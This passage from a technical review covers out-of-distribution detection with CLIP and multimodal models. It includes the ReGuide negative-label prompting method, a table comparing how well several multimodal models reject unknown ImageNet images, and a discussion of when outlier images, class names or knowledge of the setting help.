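A cleaner test would remove a concept from the pretraining data, retrain CLIP, and compare detection of that concept before and after. Individual objects are a rough substitute, because a model may recognize the type of object but not the individual. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests photographs of near-identical dwarf statues and makes a statue unknown by removing all its photographs from the reference set. Comparing images by CLIP's vectors gave an AUROC of 80.6%, and 67.4% of unknown statues were accepted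 as known when the threshold accepted 90% of known ones. DINOv3, a model that works from images alone, raised the AUROC to 92.6% and lowered the share of unknown statues accepted to 21.6%. No dictionary word would distinguish the dwarfs, so a better image encoder is more useful here than a longer list of names.

### Models that answer in text

Newer multimodal models can take an image and a list of classes and indicate that none of the classes fits. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) tested several of these models in *Reflexive Guidance*, with 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes. They listed the classes in the prompt, along with "none of these classes", and asked for a confidence in each. They then applied a softmax to all the confidences and used the highest value for a known class as the score. For comparison, they tested OpenCLIP, an openly trained version of CLIP, with the small ViT-B/32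 encoder and no negative labels.

| Model | Usable answers | NINCO, FPR95 | SSB-hard, FPR95 | All outliers, FPR95 | All outliers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 62.27% | 71.48% | 61.42% | 83.54% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 22.30% | 38.95% | 23.50% | 88.50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.9% | 21.55% | 55.24% | 32.97% | 85.74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 52.92% | 78.41% | 49.01% | 73.69% |
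| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.14% |

Without any outlier images or names, GPT-4o did much better than OpenCLIP on near outliers. The results leave out answers that broke the required format, but GPT-4o also did better when both models were scored only on the images it had answered in that format.

The 100% figures arise because some open models output a confidence score of either 0 or 100 for almost every image. If more than 5% of the known images get the lowest score, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images has to accept every image. AUROC is more informative for these models.

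Kim and colleagues' main proposal, ReGuide, first prompts the model to suggest 20 classes that look like the image and 20 that don't, then adds these names to the list as negatives. This is close to what ZOC did with a captioner, but the model is much more capable. With ReGuide, InternVL2-26B's AUROC rose from 63.11% to 93.19%. It rose only to 65.88% with names that GPT-4o suggested from the class list alone, as in EOE. Generating the names from the image evidently makes them far more relevant.

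For GPT-4o, AUROC rose from 89.85% to 94.61%, but FPR95 worsened from 19.34% to 25.66%. At a threshold that accepts only 90% of known images, the share of outliers accepted fell from 15.62% to 4.02%. Kim and colleagues trace the difference to a few known images with doubtful labels, for which the model suggests a better name than the official one.

Other tests show that this ability is uneven. In *Beyond Retraining* (2025), GPT-4o had to name the class or reply "unknown". It scored higher than a CLIP-based method on photographs of household and office objects (89.2 against 85.4), but lower on clip art (55.0 against 75.6) and flowers (53.5 against 68.8).

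*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that models give answers outside the class list even for ordinary ImageNet images, so such an answer doesn't prove that an image is an outlier. Mapping each answer to the closest listed class raised LLaVA-OV's accuracy from 43.40% to 52.66% but made almost no difference for InternVL3.5. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that multimodal models also do worse on unusual examples of common categories, which could lead a detector to reject known objects.

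Kim and colleagues compared GPT-4o and other models from 2024, which are several generations behind current ones, so the reported detection rates are probably out of date. The computation needed to run a large model, twice per image in ReGuide's case, is a more lasting drawback when the alternative takes a few thousand dot products.

### Images, names and knowledge of the setting

For everyday photographs, there is only weak evidence that users need to collect outlier images. CLIP already recognises most of what such images would show, and the most useful synthetic outliers came from photographs of the known classes.

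Specialised images are different, but adding arbitrary outliers won't necessarily help. Liznerski and colleagues used random natural photographs as outliers for detecting manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws. AUROC was about 66% to 70%, while the best methods on that benchmark reach around 99%. Pictures of cats and trucks don't show what a damaged screw looks like. A few pictures of real defects might help, and so might a better model of normal screws.

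Names are easier to collect than images and worth adding whenever someone can guess which outliers will appear. A wildlife researcher can list the local species that aren't in the classifier, and a shop can list products it doesn't sell. Names help less when CLIP can't connect them to images, as with many bird species, and not at all when the unknown object has no name of its own, as with the statues.

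Knowledge of the setting is harder to replace. Pretraining can't provide information about whether a photograph with both a known and an unknown object should pass, how harmful a false rejection would be, or whether someone will try to fool the system. Adaloglou and colleagues changed outlier images, in ways invisible to people, until their vectors resembled those of known images. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, this cut the AUROC of CLIP ViT-G with class names from 94.2% to 49.5%.

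Testing still requires collected outliers. Known images are enough to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them, but not to estimate how many outliers will pass it.
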